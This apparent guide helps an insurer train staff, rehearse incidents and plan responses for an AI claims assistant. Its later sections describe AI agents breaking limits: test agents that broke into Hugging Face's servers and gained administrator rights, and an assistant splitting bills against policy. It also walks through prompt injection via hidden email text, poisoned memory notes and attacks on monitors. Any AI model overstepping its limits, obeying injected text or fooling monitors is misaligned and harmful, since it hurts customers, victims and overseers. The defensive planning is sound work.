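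Staff need a rule they can apply in seconds when deciding what to share with an AI tool, such as asking whether they would email the text to a stranger. They also need examples of odd agent behaviour, since few people know what an agent normally does. At the insurer, these might be a reply that mentions another customer, or a payment on a claim with no photograph. A useful report gives the time and the claim number. Staff shouldn't submit the assistant's explanation as evidence, since it may be wrong.

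Senior developers need the training as much as junior ones. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Copilot helped them write working code, but none of them produced a fully secure solution with or without it. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional software engineers, years of experience did not reliably predict how securely people worked with AI assistants. Both studies cover writing code with AI rather than building agents, and neither tested a training course.

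Machine-learning staff matter only once the insurer trains a model of its own. Responders need practice with real logs from the assistant. One email normally leads to one policy lookup and one reply, so a responder who sees fourteen lookups after a single email should open the email's raw text and look for hidden instructions.

Executives need to know roughly what a shutdown costs. The assistant handles about 240 emails a working day. If a handler would need ten minutes for each, a day without the assistant would add 40 hours of work, which costs 1,400 euros. In the threat model, sending one customer's details to another costs 15,000 euros. On these figures, a day's shutdown is worthwhile if it has more than about a one-in-ten chance of preventing a single leak, which may be a lower threshold than directors used to waiting for proof expect.

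### Legal duties to train

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers "AI literacy", the knowledge and skills people need to use AI responsibly. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Providers and deployers of AI previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) stresses that organisations still have a duty, but no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. The insurer should record who took which lesson, so that it can show what measures it took.

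Article 20 of the NIS2 directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, transport and healthcare, requires member states to make training mandatory for members of management bodies, so that they can identify risks and assess their organisation's security practices. Member states only have to encourage regular training for other employees. National laws put the directive into effect, so the details vary by country.

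Insurers come under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on the computer systems of financial firms, rather than NIS2, which doesn't list insurance among its sectors. DORA makes security training compulsory for all employees and senior managers, at a level that suits their jobs, and expects board members to train regularly. A company could comply with all these laws and still run courses that barely change what people do. The evidence from phishing suggests such courses are common.

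### What the phishing trials found

In a phishing attack, a deceptive email tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a malicious file. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Clicks are easy to count, so researchers can compare trained staff with an untrained control group.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare provider. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received one simulated phishing email a month. Employees in four groups saw a lesson if they clicked the link. Depending on the group, the lesson was a page to read or a set of interactive questions, and it covered either phishing in general or the email they had just clicked on. The control group saw only an error page after clicking.

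Averaged over the ten emails, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. For the insurer, that would mean 34 fewer clicks on a fake email sent to all 2,000 staff. The choice of email made far more difference, with 1.8 per cent of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8 per cent on one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once. The provider also required an annual security course, and Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked.

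One reason for the small effect is that few people read the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of them. People who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who left one unfinished. They may already have been more careful, but Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself helped, because people who finished a page of text did no better than those who abandoned one.

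An earlier ETH Zurich study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found that training could do harm. The researchers sent eight fake phishing emails over 15 months to 14,733 employees of a large company. Half of the employees were assigned to see a training page if they fell for one. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack.

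Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over a few weeks, and this time the lesson seemed to help. Among people who fell for at least one email, 0.7 per cent of the trained group fell for all three, against 7.9 per cent of the control group, but these figures represent only one person and ten people. Some employees got no lesson and instead received an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second mistake would mean compulsory training. They did at least as well as those who got the lesson, so the benefit probably comes from the reminder rather than the lesson's content. A box of chocolates for reporting fake emails made no noticeable difference.

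The content of the page may still matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 staff. People who had clicked once were more likely to click again, mostly because some people are always more likely to click. The click and the lesson after it also seemed to slightly increase the risk. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this extra risk, while pages that pointed out the warning signs in the fake email slightly increased it. The university hadn't assigned the pages at random, so these results depend on statistical adjustments.

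Warnings worked much better than lessons in the 15-month study. Employees who saw no warning above the fake emails took 2,994 dangerous actions, while a group of about the same size that saw a short warning took 998. However, the company put these warnings only on its fake emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

Employees were also good at reporting fake emails. About 10 per cent of their reports arrived within five minutes and at least 30 per cent within half an hour. They kept reporting for the whole 15 months, and those who were told their reports were correct reported more.

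### What carries over to AI

Unlike phishing, prompt injection targets a model, so it can work without any employee clicking on anything. Teaching 2,000 people about hidden white text would therefore do little to protect the claims assistant. When a handler pastes data into a chatbot, nobody is tricking them. They want to finish a report quickly. A lesson can tell the handler which tool the insurer has approved. A warning that appears when someone pastes a policy number into an unapproved site looks more promising, by analogy with the email warnings, but the analogy is untested.

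Reporting probably carries over best. In the 15-month study, about 21,000 employees could report emails with a button, and they reported 7,191 that weren't part of the test. At that rate, the insurer's staff would send about ten reports a week, which one analyst could read. Reports of odd agent behaviour may be rarer and harder to judge, but staff could use the same button to report both, and the insurer could reply to every report.

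Approving an agent's work is more like spotting phishing, because approvers have to notice something wrong in material that looks fine. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes. Those who missed the mistakes were often highly confident because they had run general checks, but those checks couldn't have exposed the mistakes. Telling approvers to be careful is unlikely to fix this. Training should give them a specific check, such as comparing the photograph with the repair bill before looking at the assistant's recommendation.

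Trials of training about AI are rare and small. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) randomly gave 151 US adults one of two three-minute lessons. One taught them to think for themselves before relying on AI and to check its claims elsewhere. The other covered passwords, backups and software updates. On an 18-question test straight afterwards, the first group scored 65.3 per cent and the second 57.4 per cent, a gap of about one and a half questions. Some gap was likely because the first group had just studied the subject of the test. Its advantage on questions about spotting threats was too small to rule out chance. The trial did not measure behaviour at work or test people again a month later, when the effect may have faded.

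The insurer should therefore keep general training short. An hour for all 2,000 staff would cost 70,000 euros at 35 euros an hour, more than its two outside tests. Ten minutes would cost about 11,700 euros and be long enough to explain the approved tools and the reporting button. A one-line reminder every month or two would probably do more than a longer course. The insurer could spend the money saved on training the few dozen people who build, approve or investigate agents.

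### How tabletop exercises and live drills work

A tabletop exercise is a discussion of an invented incident. The organiser picks a decision that the company might get wrong, then writes a story that forces people to make that decision. A facilitator reveals the story in stages, often called "injects", and the participants say what they would do. An observer notes what they decide, how long it takes and which facts they don't know. The group then lists fixes for the gaps, each with an owner and a date.

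In a live drill, people use real tools on a real or test system, usually without warning. A drill can measure three periods:

- Time to detect runs from the first harmful action until someone recognises it.
- Time to decide runs from then until someone with authority orders a shutdown.
- Time to shut down runs from the order until the agent's last action.

A tabletop exercise mainly measures how long people take to decide, because the facilitator supplies the alert and nobody touches a system. But it is cheap and brings in executives who would never join a drill.

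### An exercise for the insurer

The two-hour exercise is set on the Monday after a hailstorm, when 1,200 emails are waiting. On Friday, developers released a feature that lets insurance brokers ask about several clients' policies in one email. The release also accidentally switched off the check that matches a policy to the sender's address, for every sender. The participants don't know this at the start. They are a claims handler, an analyst from the security operations centre, the AI security lead, the identity engineer, the lead developer for claims, the head of claims, the data protection officer and the CISO.

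| Time in the story | What the facilitator reveals | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | A customer phones to say that the assistant's reply contained a stranger's address. | The handler reports it at once, with the time and claim number. |
| 09:25 | The log shows that the assistant opened 14 policies after one email. | The analyst reads the raw email, finds the hidden text and searches for similar cases. |
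| 09:40 | There have been 20 such replies since 08:00. The head of claims objects to a shutdown because customers with smashed windscreens are waiting. | Someone with authority stops the assistant, and handlers take over the urgent claims. |
| 09:45 | The CISO's phone rings, and she has to leave the room. | Her deputy knows that he can give the order. |
| 09:55 | The identity engineer has disabled the account, but replies are still going out. The email service accepts the assistant's current key until it expires. | The engineer revokes the key and holds all outgoing replies. |
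| 10:30 | The developers have a fix and want to restart the assistant. | The security lead first asks for a test with 50 other people's policies. |

The observer gives the group two points for each good response it finds without help, one if it needs a hint, and none if it misses the response. The observer also times the discussion after the 09:40 announcement. If the group argues for 20 minutes, that is useful for it to know, whatever its score.

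A live drill could repeat the story on a test copy of the assistant with invented customers. One person outside the drill should know about it and be able to stop it, or the data protection officer might report an imaginary leak to the regulator. If staff take 70 minutes to detect the leak, 30 to decide what to do and 30 to shut the assistant down, an assistant sending 12 bad replies an hour will send 26, 14 of them before anyone notices. An alarm for any email from a non-broker that opens more than one policy might cut detection to five minutes and prevent 13 bad replies, whereas an instant decision would prevent only six.

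### The US government's exercises, and the evidence for rehearsing

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, held its first AI tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. The exercise lasted four hours, according to CyberScoop, and CISA lists Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI among the participants. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports participants saying that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. CISA also published the three-module scenario document, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, so other organisations can use parts of it.

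Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted a second exercise. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the series was meant to find out what companies and governments should share during an AI incident and how they should work together. CISA used both exercises to refine its AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, which it promised to update regularly.

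The threat has changed since then. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop in 2024 that an AI incident could mean danger to an AI system or to another system that an AI had created. Neither description quite fits a control incident, in which an agent breaks its limits by itself, so a company that uses the 2024 material should also rehearse one.

There is little evidence that tabletop exercises improve responses to real incidents. No controlled trials like those on phishing appear to exist, and CISA's exercises were meant to improve cooperation, so they can't show whether the companies would now respond faster. The closest evidence is the New York study of threat modelling, which, like tabletop exercises, relied on structured discussion, but it had no control group.

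Fake phishing emails are also a kind of live drill, and researchers have tested them far more thoroughly. They are a good measure of how quickly staff report a threat, but they improve behaviour only slightly. The insurer should probably expect the same of its own drills and run them mainly to find faults. If a drill shows that the assistant's key still works after the engineer disables the account, the engineer can fix that permanently, even if other staff soon forget the drill.

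## What belongs in an incident response plan for AI?

An incident response plan defines which events count as incidents, names the people who make the decisions, and sets out the work from the first alert to the final review. Playbooks give the steps for each type of incident. The insurer already has a plan for stolen laptops and ransom demands, so it should extend that plan to AI instead of writing a second one.

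### Which events count

US federal law and NIST's general guidance use the same definition of a cybersecurity incident. It covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or computer systems without lawful authority, and violations of law, security policies or acceptable-use rules. Imminent threats of either kind also count.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (16 October 2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has put on a task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so splitting a repair bill could count even if the insurer never wrote a rule against it. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming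 a control incident but did not become one.

The definition excludes prompt injection because the agencies treat an attacker's hidden text as an instruction. They treat a backdoor deliberately planted in a model the same way.

Distinguishing prompt injections from control incidents is useful because they need different investigations, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* also argues. After a prompt injection, responders can look for the sender, block addresses and search for similar text. After a control incident, they would waste time looking for an intruder and should instead ask why the agent's task, training or permissions led it to break its limits.

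| Event at the insurer | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email gets a false claim paid | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed the assistant |
| A thief logs in with the assistant's key | Yes | No, because the assistant did nothing |
| The assistant splits an 1,800-euro bill to clear a backlog | Arguably, because it breaks a payment policy | Yes, if the breach is significant |
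| The assistant tries to split a bill, and the payment system stops the second payment | Arguably, as a threatened breach of policy | No, a near-miss |
| After a model change, the assistant refuses honest claims | Probably not | No, because it stays within its limits |

The two definitions overlap more than the agencies suggest, because the older one includes breaches of policy, whoever commits them. Neither covers the last row well, although wrongly refused claims could cost the insurer more than a few false ones. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, uses a broader term that covers any unexpected behaviour by an AI system that departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than an organisation or society will tolerate. It also notes that staff often detect these events as ordinary security incidents and only later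 trace them to the AI.

The insurer's plan should therefore cover any event in which an AI system causes harm, exceeds its limits or nearly does either. The incident form can record the cause separately, as an attacker, the agent, a malfunction or "unknown", and should default to "unknown". An expert at the identity-security vendor BeyondTrust gives a practical reason for this in an article the company sponsored on the news site BleepingComputer. At the start of an incident, investigators rarely know why an agent acted, but they can find out whose credentials it used.

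### Severity levels and decision-makers

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses in advance, but leave the scoring method to future work. The insurer can write its own scoring method in an afternoon.

| Level | Test | Example | Who takes charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | A control prevented the harm | The payment system stops half of a split bill | Duty analyst records it, and the AI security lead reads all of them weekly |
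| Low | Possible loss under 5,000 euros, with no personal data exposed | A handler misreads a reply from the assistant and overpays one claim | Duty analyst |
| Serious | Possible loss of 5,000 euros or more, or the details of up to 100 customers exposed | Dozens of similar false claims overnight | AI security lead, or a named senior analyst |
| Critical | More than 100 customers' details exposed, an outside organisation harmed, or an agent that staff cannot stop | A thief copies the policy records | CISO, or her named deputy |

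The analyst should score an incident by the possible loss, because the loss so far can be misleading. One false payment of 490 euros could be serious if the same wording works every time, because an attacker could repeat it up to the daily payment ceiling. The analyst should score the incident as serious until somebody shows that the trick cannot be repeated.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS Open, includes a sample division of roles in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). In this sample, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer does the technical work. Lawyers advise on whether to take the model offline, and communications staff write messages to outsiders.

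At the insurer, the AI security lead would usually be the commander and the lead developer for claims would be the engineer. But the plan should let any duty analyst stop the assistant without asking permission. A day without it costs about 1,400 euros in handlers' time, which is cheap compared with leaving it running for an hour until a manager returns a call. Restarting it after a serious or critical incident should need the CISO's signature, because by then there is time to consider the decision.

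### What changes in each phase

NIST (2025) revised SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, to spread the work of responding across all six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework. The Coalition for Secure AI and Japan AISI both build on that guide. The phases stay much the same for AI, but the work in each one changes.

Detection has to cover what a system reads and does as well as who logs in. The Coalition recommends recording the time, the identity behind each action, the full prompt and answer, the model version, the documents retrieved, the tools called, and a session number that ties them together. It also lists the volume of text and the response time, because an unusual volume can mean that somebody is copying the model or trying to exhaust the service. Five signals would probably serve the insurer better than a general search for odd behaviour:

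- a payment on a claim with no photograph
- one email followed by lookups of several policies
- a new saved note about when to approve claims
- several payments of the same amount within an hour
- any lookup of a decoy policy, which belongs to no real customer

Decoys give few false alarms, since no legitimate email should lead the assistant to one. NIST, NSA and CISA suggest using them to catch agents that have exceeded their limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also warn that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it, as National Law Review explains. If the insurer used a second language model to look for suspicious emails, text hidden in an email might fool both that model and the assistant. Simple rules in ordinary software should therefore trigger the insurer's most important alarms.

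Containment has more options than disconnecting a machine, and each one leaves something running.

| Step | What it stops | What it may leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Hold pending payments | Money that hasn't left yet | Replies to customers |
| Disable one tool | New payments, for example | Everything else the agent can do |
| Revoke the agent's keys | All its actions through those accounts | Other agents that read the same false data |
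| Return to an earlier model or prompt | A fault that came with the new version | Prompt injection and false notes in memory |
| Switch to a manual process | All of the agent's work | Actions it has already started |

Keys need particular care because some are for other companies' services. BeyondTrust's article describes how OpenCode, an AI coding service, told some users in October that their keys to outside AI providers had leaked. Only the account holder can cancel such a key with the provider that issued it, and they may not know it has leaked. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to 1,700 dollars in one night. The insurer's inventory should record who issued each key and how to cancel it at a weekend.

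Japan AISI wants organisations to stop only the part of an AI system at fault. It rates systems on whether staff can see why the AI acted and whether they can control it. Staff who have control but can't see the cause tend to switch off too much, and staff without control can't intervene even when they can see the cause.

Shutting down only the faulty part is a good design aim, but in the first hour staff rarely know which part is at fault. In Japan AISI's illustrative future scenarios, an incident-response AI finds the fault and isolates it automatically. A team of twelve can't build that soon, and it would add another model for attackers to fool. Stopping the whole assistant first and then restoring parts suits the insurer, because a day's shutdown costs little. A hospital whose AI helps sort emergency patients would have much more reason to invest in partial shutdowns.

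Responders then have to save evidence that may soon disappear. Because a model's answers vary, running the email again may not show what happened the first time. The insurer should save:

- the raw email, including any text that a reader wouldn't see
- the standing instructions and model version in force at the time
- the assistant's saved notes, and any records it looked up
- every answer, request and payment, in order
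- the requests that other systems refused

Logs should include refused requests, which show what an agent was trying to do. Many systems record only what succeeded, but NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to keep refusals too. The logs also have to link actions to the request that caused them, because one request can lead to many actions. In BeyondTrust's own research, coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests.

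The Coalition advises making copies before containment, but payments could go out while staff copy files. The insurer can avoid this by sorting containment steps according to whether they can destroy evidence. Staff should hold payments and revoke keys at once, because neither step destroys evidence. They should make the copies before clearing the assistant's memory, changing its prompt or rebuilding its server, because those steps can destroy evidence.

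The insurer cannot copy the weights of a bought-in model, so it also depends on the supplier. In one of Japan AISI's invented scenarios, a company's planning agent reads a report with hidden instructions and ships goods in the middle of the night. The developer insists that the model is normal, the provider blames an unexpected command, and the company never finds the cause. A contract should therefore require the supplier to answer questions during an incident and preserve its own records. Participants in NIST's May workshop also asked for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' duties, according to ExecutiveGov.

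Before an incident, lawyers should settle how prompts and logs will be saved and whether lawyers will direct the investigation. National Law Review points out that saving these records can conflict with privacy rules and deletion schedules, and that an investigation report may not be confidential unless lawyers direct the work.

Removing the cause is harder when data has been altered. Reference data is the easiest to fix, since staff can restore the correct repair prices from a backup. A false note in an agent's memory may have led the agent to write others, so deleting the one that staff found may not be enough. It is safer to restore all the notes from before the first hostile email and then add back the good later ones by hand. In its sample playbook for memory attacks, the Coalition has staff delete or relabel the false records, then retrain or reset the agent if the attack affected how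 it plans.

Poisoned training data is harder to fix, because deleting it doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The organisation has to return to an earlier version of the model or retrain it without the bad records. That requires knowing which records went into which version, so the Coalition asks organisations to track when users' inputs enter training data. If the insurer ever trains a model on past claims, it will need to track this from the first day.

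Before restarting an AI system after an incident, organisations should check that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanism work, according to NIST, NSA and CISA. The agencies also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. For the replay, organisations should repeat the attack on a test copy of the system and check that someone received the alarm. Whoever approves the restart should write down the risk that remains.

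The Coalition recommends holding the review within one to two weeks of the end of the incident and looking for faults in the system rather than someone to blame. Near-misses should be reviewed the same way because they reveal weaknesses while doing little harm. Eurasia Review's article proposes a common record for them: the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how staff contained it, and the effects. An analyst could fill in a form with those five headings in perhaps ten minutes, and the answers should be used to update the threat model.

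### Guides for different readers

The published guides differ mainly in whom they address.

| Guide | Main readers | Most useful for | Limits for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI, October 2025 | Responders, engineers and security chiefs | Log fields, roles, containment by type of system, sample playbooks | Sample playbooks that give no times for their steps, and some long checklists |
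| Japan AISI, January 2026 | Executives, security teams and policymakers, including at small firms | Deciding what staff must be able to see and stop | A concept, with detailed procedures still to come |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Stopping agents, saving evidence, restarting safely | Prompt injection falls outside its definition of a control incident |

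OWASP also published an incident response guide for generative AI in 2025, and a team that already uses OWASP's risk lists may want to read the two together. The insurer should probably start with the Coalition's framework, because it covers attacks on deployed systems and includes playbooks that staff can adapt. The playbooks come in CACAO, a machine-readable format, so a company with the right tools could automate some of the steps.

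The October document is 14 pages long, according to the Arabic-language report on BeyondTrust's article. Its ten practices are voluntary and fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | What the agencies recommend | What the insurer could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Narrow permissions, single-use infrastructure, a monitored gateway to the network, a fast way to stop agents; severity scores, drills, outside auditors, a risk assessment before work starts | Nearly all of it, on a smaller scale |
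| Detect | 3. Monitoring<br>4. Secure monitors | Watch the model, the software around it, the machine and the network; keep agents away from logs; attack the monitors to test them | Decoys, separate logs and simple rules |
| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Save weights, training checkpoints, logs and refused actions; stop the agents involved and pause similar ones; revoke any credentials they accessed | Everything except the weights and checkpoints |
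| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Rebuild from verified copies, fix the weaknesses, replay the incident, record the remaining risk | All of it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Tell the owners of compromised systems, meet legal duties, share control incidents and near-misses with the agencies, publish details where appropriate | Notices to affected parties, and its own regulators' rules |

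Several recommendations go further than ordinary security practice. Organisations should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, so a forgotten test account that a human intruder might never notice is more dangerous. They should check key facts in an investigation with humans and with models from a different family than the one involved, presumably because related models may share faults. They should let AI systems attack their controls in tests only where a system that strays outside the test could not harm critical systems.

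The shutdown advice also applies to agents other than the one that misbehaved. If two of a company's agents use the same model, instructions and tools, whatever made one misbehave may also affect the other. The insurer has one agent today, but this will matter when it adds a second.

### Do the ten practices leave deployers and victims out?

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, argues in TechRadar that the ten practices leave victims exposed. He objects that they serve the laboratories that run the agents, exclude prompt injection and leave identity logs out of monitoring.

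The agencies say that laboratories are their main audience. CISA describes the focus as "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA, and the document adds only that the practices may also apply to deployers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw partly on a NIST centre's experience of testing frontier models. It is reasonable to write a guide for one audience, but National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether companies design and deploy AI reasonably. If courts use them that way, or insurers do in their questionnaires, a deployer could meet the benchmark by following all ten practices and still be badly prepared for its most likely attack.

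The complaint about victims is partly right, because the agencies treat them mainly as people who receive information. They want organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. They also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report a problem. A company under attack by someone else's agent sees an ordinary intrusion that may move unusually fast. It can follow ordinary guidance to contain the intrusion, but can't tell what the agent was trying to do until the operator shares its records.

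The point about identity logs is the most convincing for deployers. National Law Review lists four layers that organisations should monitor under the practices: the model, the software around it, the machine and the network. Accounts and keys are not among them, although the agencies recommend narrow access and revoking credentials after an incident. At the insurer, an agent misusing the policy records would look normal on the network, but a log of which account opened which policy would reveal the misuse at once. BeyondTrust's expert thinks the guidance is strongest on identity, even though the word rarely appears in it. Both vendors sell related products, so neither reading is neutral, but adding account logs as a fifth layer costs the insurer little.

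Excluding prompt injection does less harm than it seems, provided that readers know about the exclusion. Prompt injection still fits the ordinary definition of an incident, and the steps for evidence and restart also work for it. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering filling the gap with a Part A of its general guide, covering cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. Until those documents appear, a deployer has to combine the ten practices with a guide that covers attacks, such as the Coalition's.

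### A playbook for false payments

The insurer waits until 15:00 the next day to release each payment the assistant orders. A fraud ring has bought 40 cheap policies under false names. At 11:00 on Monday, the ring emails a claim for 480 euros under one of these policies. The email contains hidden text saying that a senior handler has allowed Harrow Garage to claim without photographs, with an instruction to save this for future claims. The assistant approves the payment and saves the note.

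The other 39 emails contain no hidden text because the attack no longer depends on it. Each is a claim for 480 euros for work at Harrow Garage, with no photograph. By 09:00 on Tuesday the assistant has ordered 40 false payments, worth 19,200 euros in total, and the 14 it ordered on Monday will go out at 15:00.

| Time | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | Claims handler | Reports a payment on a claim with no photograph, and gives the claim number |
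| 09:10 | Duty analyst | Sees in the log that the assistant relied on a saved note, finds 39 more payments like it, scores the incident as serious and calls the AI security lead |
| 09:20 | Payments manager | Holds all 147 of the assistant's unpaid orders, including the honest ones |
| 09:25 | Identity engineer | Revokes the assistant's current key, disables its account and checks that its actions have stopped |
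| 09:30 | Lead developer for claims | Copies the notes, standing instructions, model version and logs to a store that the assistant can't reach |
| 10:00 | Head of claims | Assigns five handlers to the mailbox and five to check the 147 payments |
| 11:00 | Duty analyst | Traces the note to Monday's email, then searches for earlier emails with similar text and for other false notes |
| 11:30 | Data protection officer | Checks the log for customers' details sent to the wrong person, and starts the check on legal reporting duties |
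| 12:00 | Payments manager | Cancels the 40 false payments and passes the names to the fraud team |
| 13:00 | Lead developer for claims | Restores the notes from an earlier copy and prepares two fixes |
| 15:00 | Payments manager | Releases Monday's 82 honest payments on time |
| 15:30 | AI security lead | Replays the attack on a test copy, and tests the alarm, the logs and the shutdown |
| 17:00 | CISO | Decides whether to restart, and signs a note of the remaining risk |
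| Wednesday 09:00 | Head of claims | Restarts the assistant, with a handler approving every payment for two days |

The AI security lead is in command from 09:10. She keeps a written record of each decision and tells the supplier what happened once the immediate danger is over. She should also have a short message ready for customers whose claims are late.

The 09:20 step holds legitimate payments too, because nobody yet knows whether there are other false notes. Checking 147 payments at four minutes each takes nearly ten hours, or about two hours with five handlers. If the insurer assigned only one handler, Monday's legitimate payments would miss the 15:00 deadline.

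The 11:00 search should go back further than the first known email, since attackers often test a trick on a small scale first. The analyst finds that two of the same customers were each granted 480 euros the previous Thursday, and that both emails contained hidden text. Those payments left on Friday, so the payments manager asks the bank to recall them. Because Sunday's copy of the notes was made after those emails, the developer restores Wednesday night's copy instead.

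A responder who followed the wrong sample playbook might miss the note. The Coalition's playbook for prompt injection through user input calls for suspending the user's session, alerting the security operations centre and recording the incident. Those steps would deal with Monday's email but leave the note in place, and the assistant would continue to approve claims from Harrow Garage. The Coalition covers memory in a separate playbook, so the insurer's playbook should combine the two.

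The developer's two fixes make the payment system reject any claim without a photograph and limit each saved note to the claim it came from. The head of claims and the AI security lead approve both changes, as the insurer's policy requires. The replay of Monday's email passes even if the model still saves a false note, provided the note affects no other claim, the payment system blocks the payment and the alarm goes off. If the changes take longer than an afternoon, handlers continue to do the work by hand.

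The insurer loses at most 960 euros to the fraud. The handlers' time costs about 1,740 euros (1,400 for a day without the assistant and 340 for checking payments). The responders lose most of a working day. If the first report had come after 15:00, the insurer would have paid out another 6,720 euros. Without the hold, it would have paid out the whole 19,200 euros.

The same attack would be harder to handle on a Saturday night, because a team of twelve can't watch alerts around the clock. The hold and the daily ceiling would still limit the damage, and the payment system could automatically freeze the assistant's orders after several for identical amounts within an hour. Somebody would have to be on call to decide whether the freeze was a mistake.

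At the review the following week, the group should return to its threat table. The group had ranked tampering with repair prices or the assistant's notes seventh and expected it about once in ten years. It had assumed that the attacker would need access to the insurer's systems, but Monday's attacker needed only an email address and a cheap policy.

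## How well did organisations respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

In the insurer's invented fraud, a claims handler noticed the false payments the next morning. The organisations involved in the real AI incidents of 2026 often took much longer. Four responses have left enough of a public record to time:

- Hugging Face's, as the victim of a break-in by AI agents in July.
- OpenAI's, because its agents carried out that break-in during a test.
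- Anthropic's, after this developer of the Claude models found that they had broken into outsiders' systems during tests.
- OpenAI's again, after one of its models got into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics.

No attacker directed the agents in any of these cases. Most of the timings come from the companies' own accounts. The responders did not have the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, which came out later.

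### Hugging Face as the victim

The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. By 22:43 that day they held administrator rights over several internal clusters (groups of servers), according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze of Hugging Face's 27 July report. The security team cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action was at 14:14. The agents were inside for about 58 hours and reached some of the most powerful accounts within the first 18.

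It is unclear when a person at Hugging Face first realised what was happening. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring, in which language models sort security alerts and staff review the important ones. But according to noze, the later report says that several security tools raised signals and nothing connected or prioritised them in time, so nobody understood the full extent of the attack while it was happening. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on the Saturday, so the company would have known for most of the 58 hours that something was wrong.

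These accounts are consistent if the AI triage found the attack but people responded too slowly to the alert. The company later changed its system so that a serious alert pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which supports this reading.

Hugging Face cleaned up thoroughly. It closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised servers, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also hired outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, lists mass credential rotation and rebuilt infrastructure among the measures that worked.

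A co-author of that paper, writing for SANS, explains why rebuilding mattered so much. Agents can unintentionally fabricate large amounts of evidence, so responders may waste days on an attack path that never existed. Reinstalling servers from copies known to be clean is safer. The co-author admits a bias towards the paper, but the advice also suits a small team, which can rebuild a server much faster than it can explain everything an agent did there.

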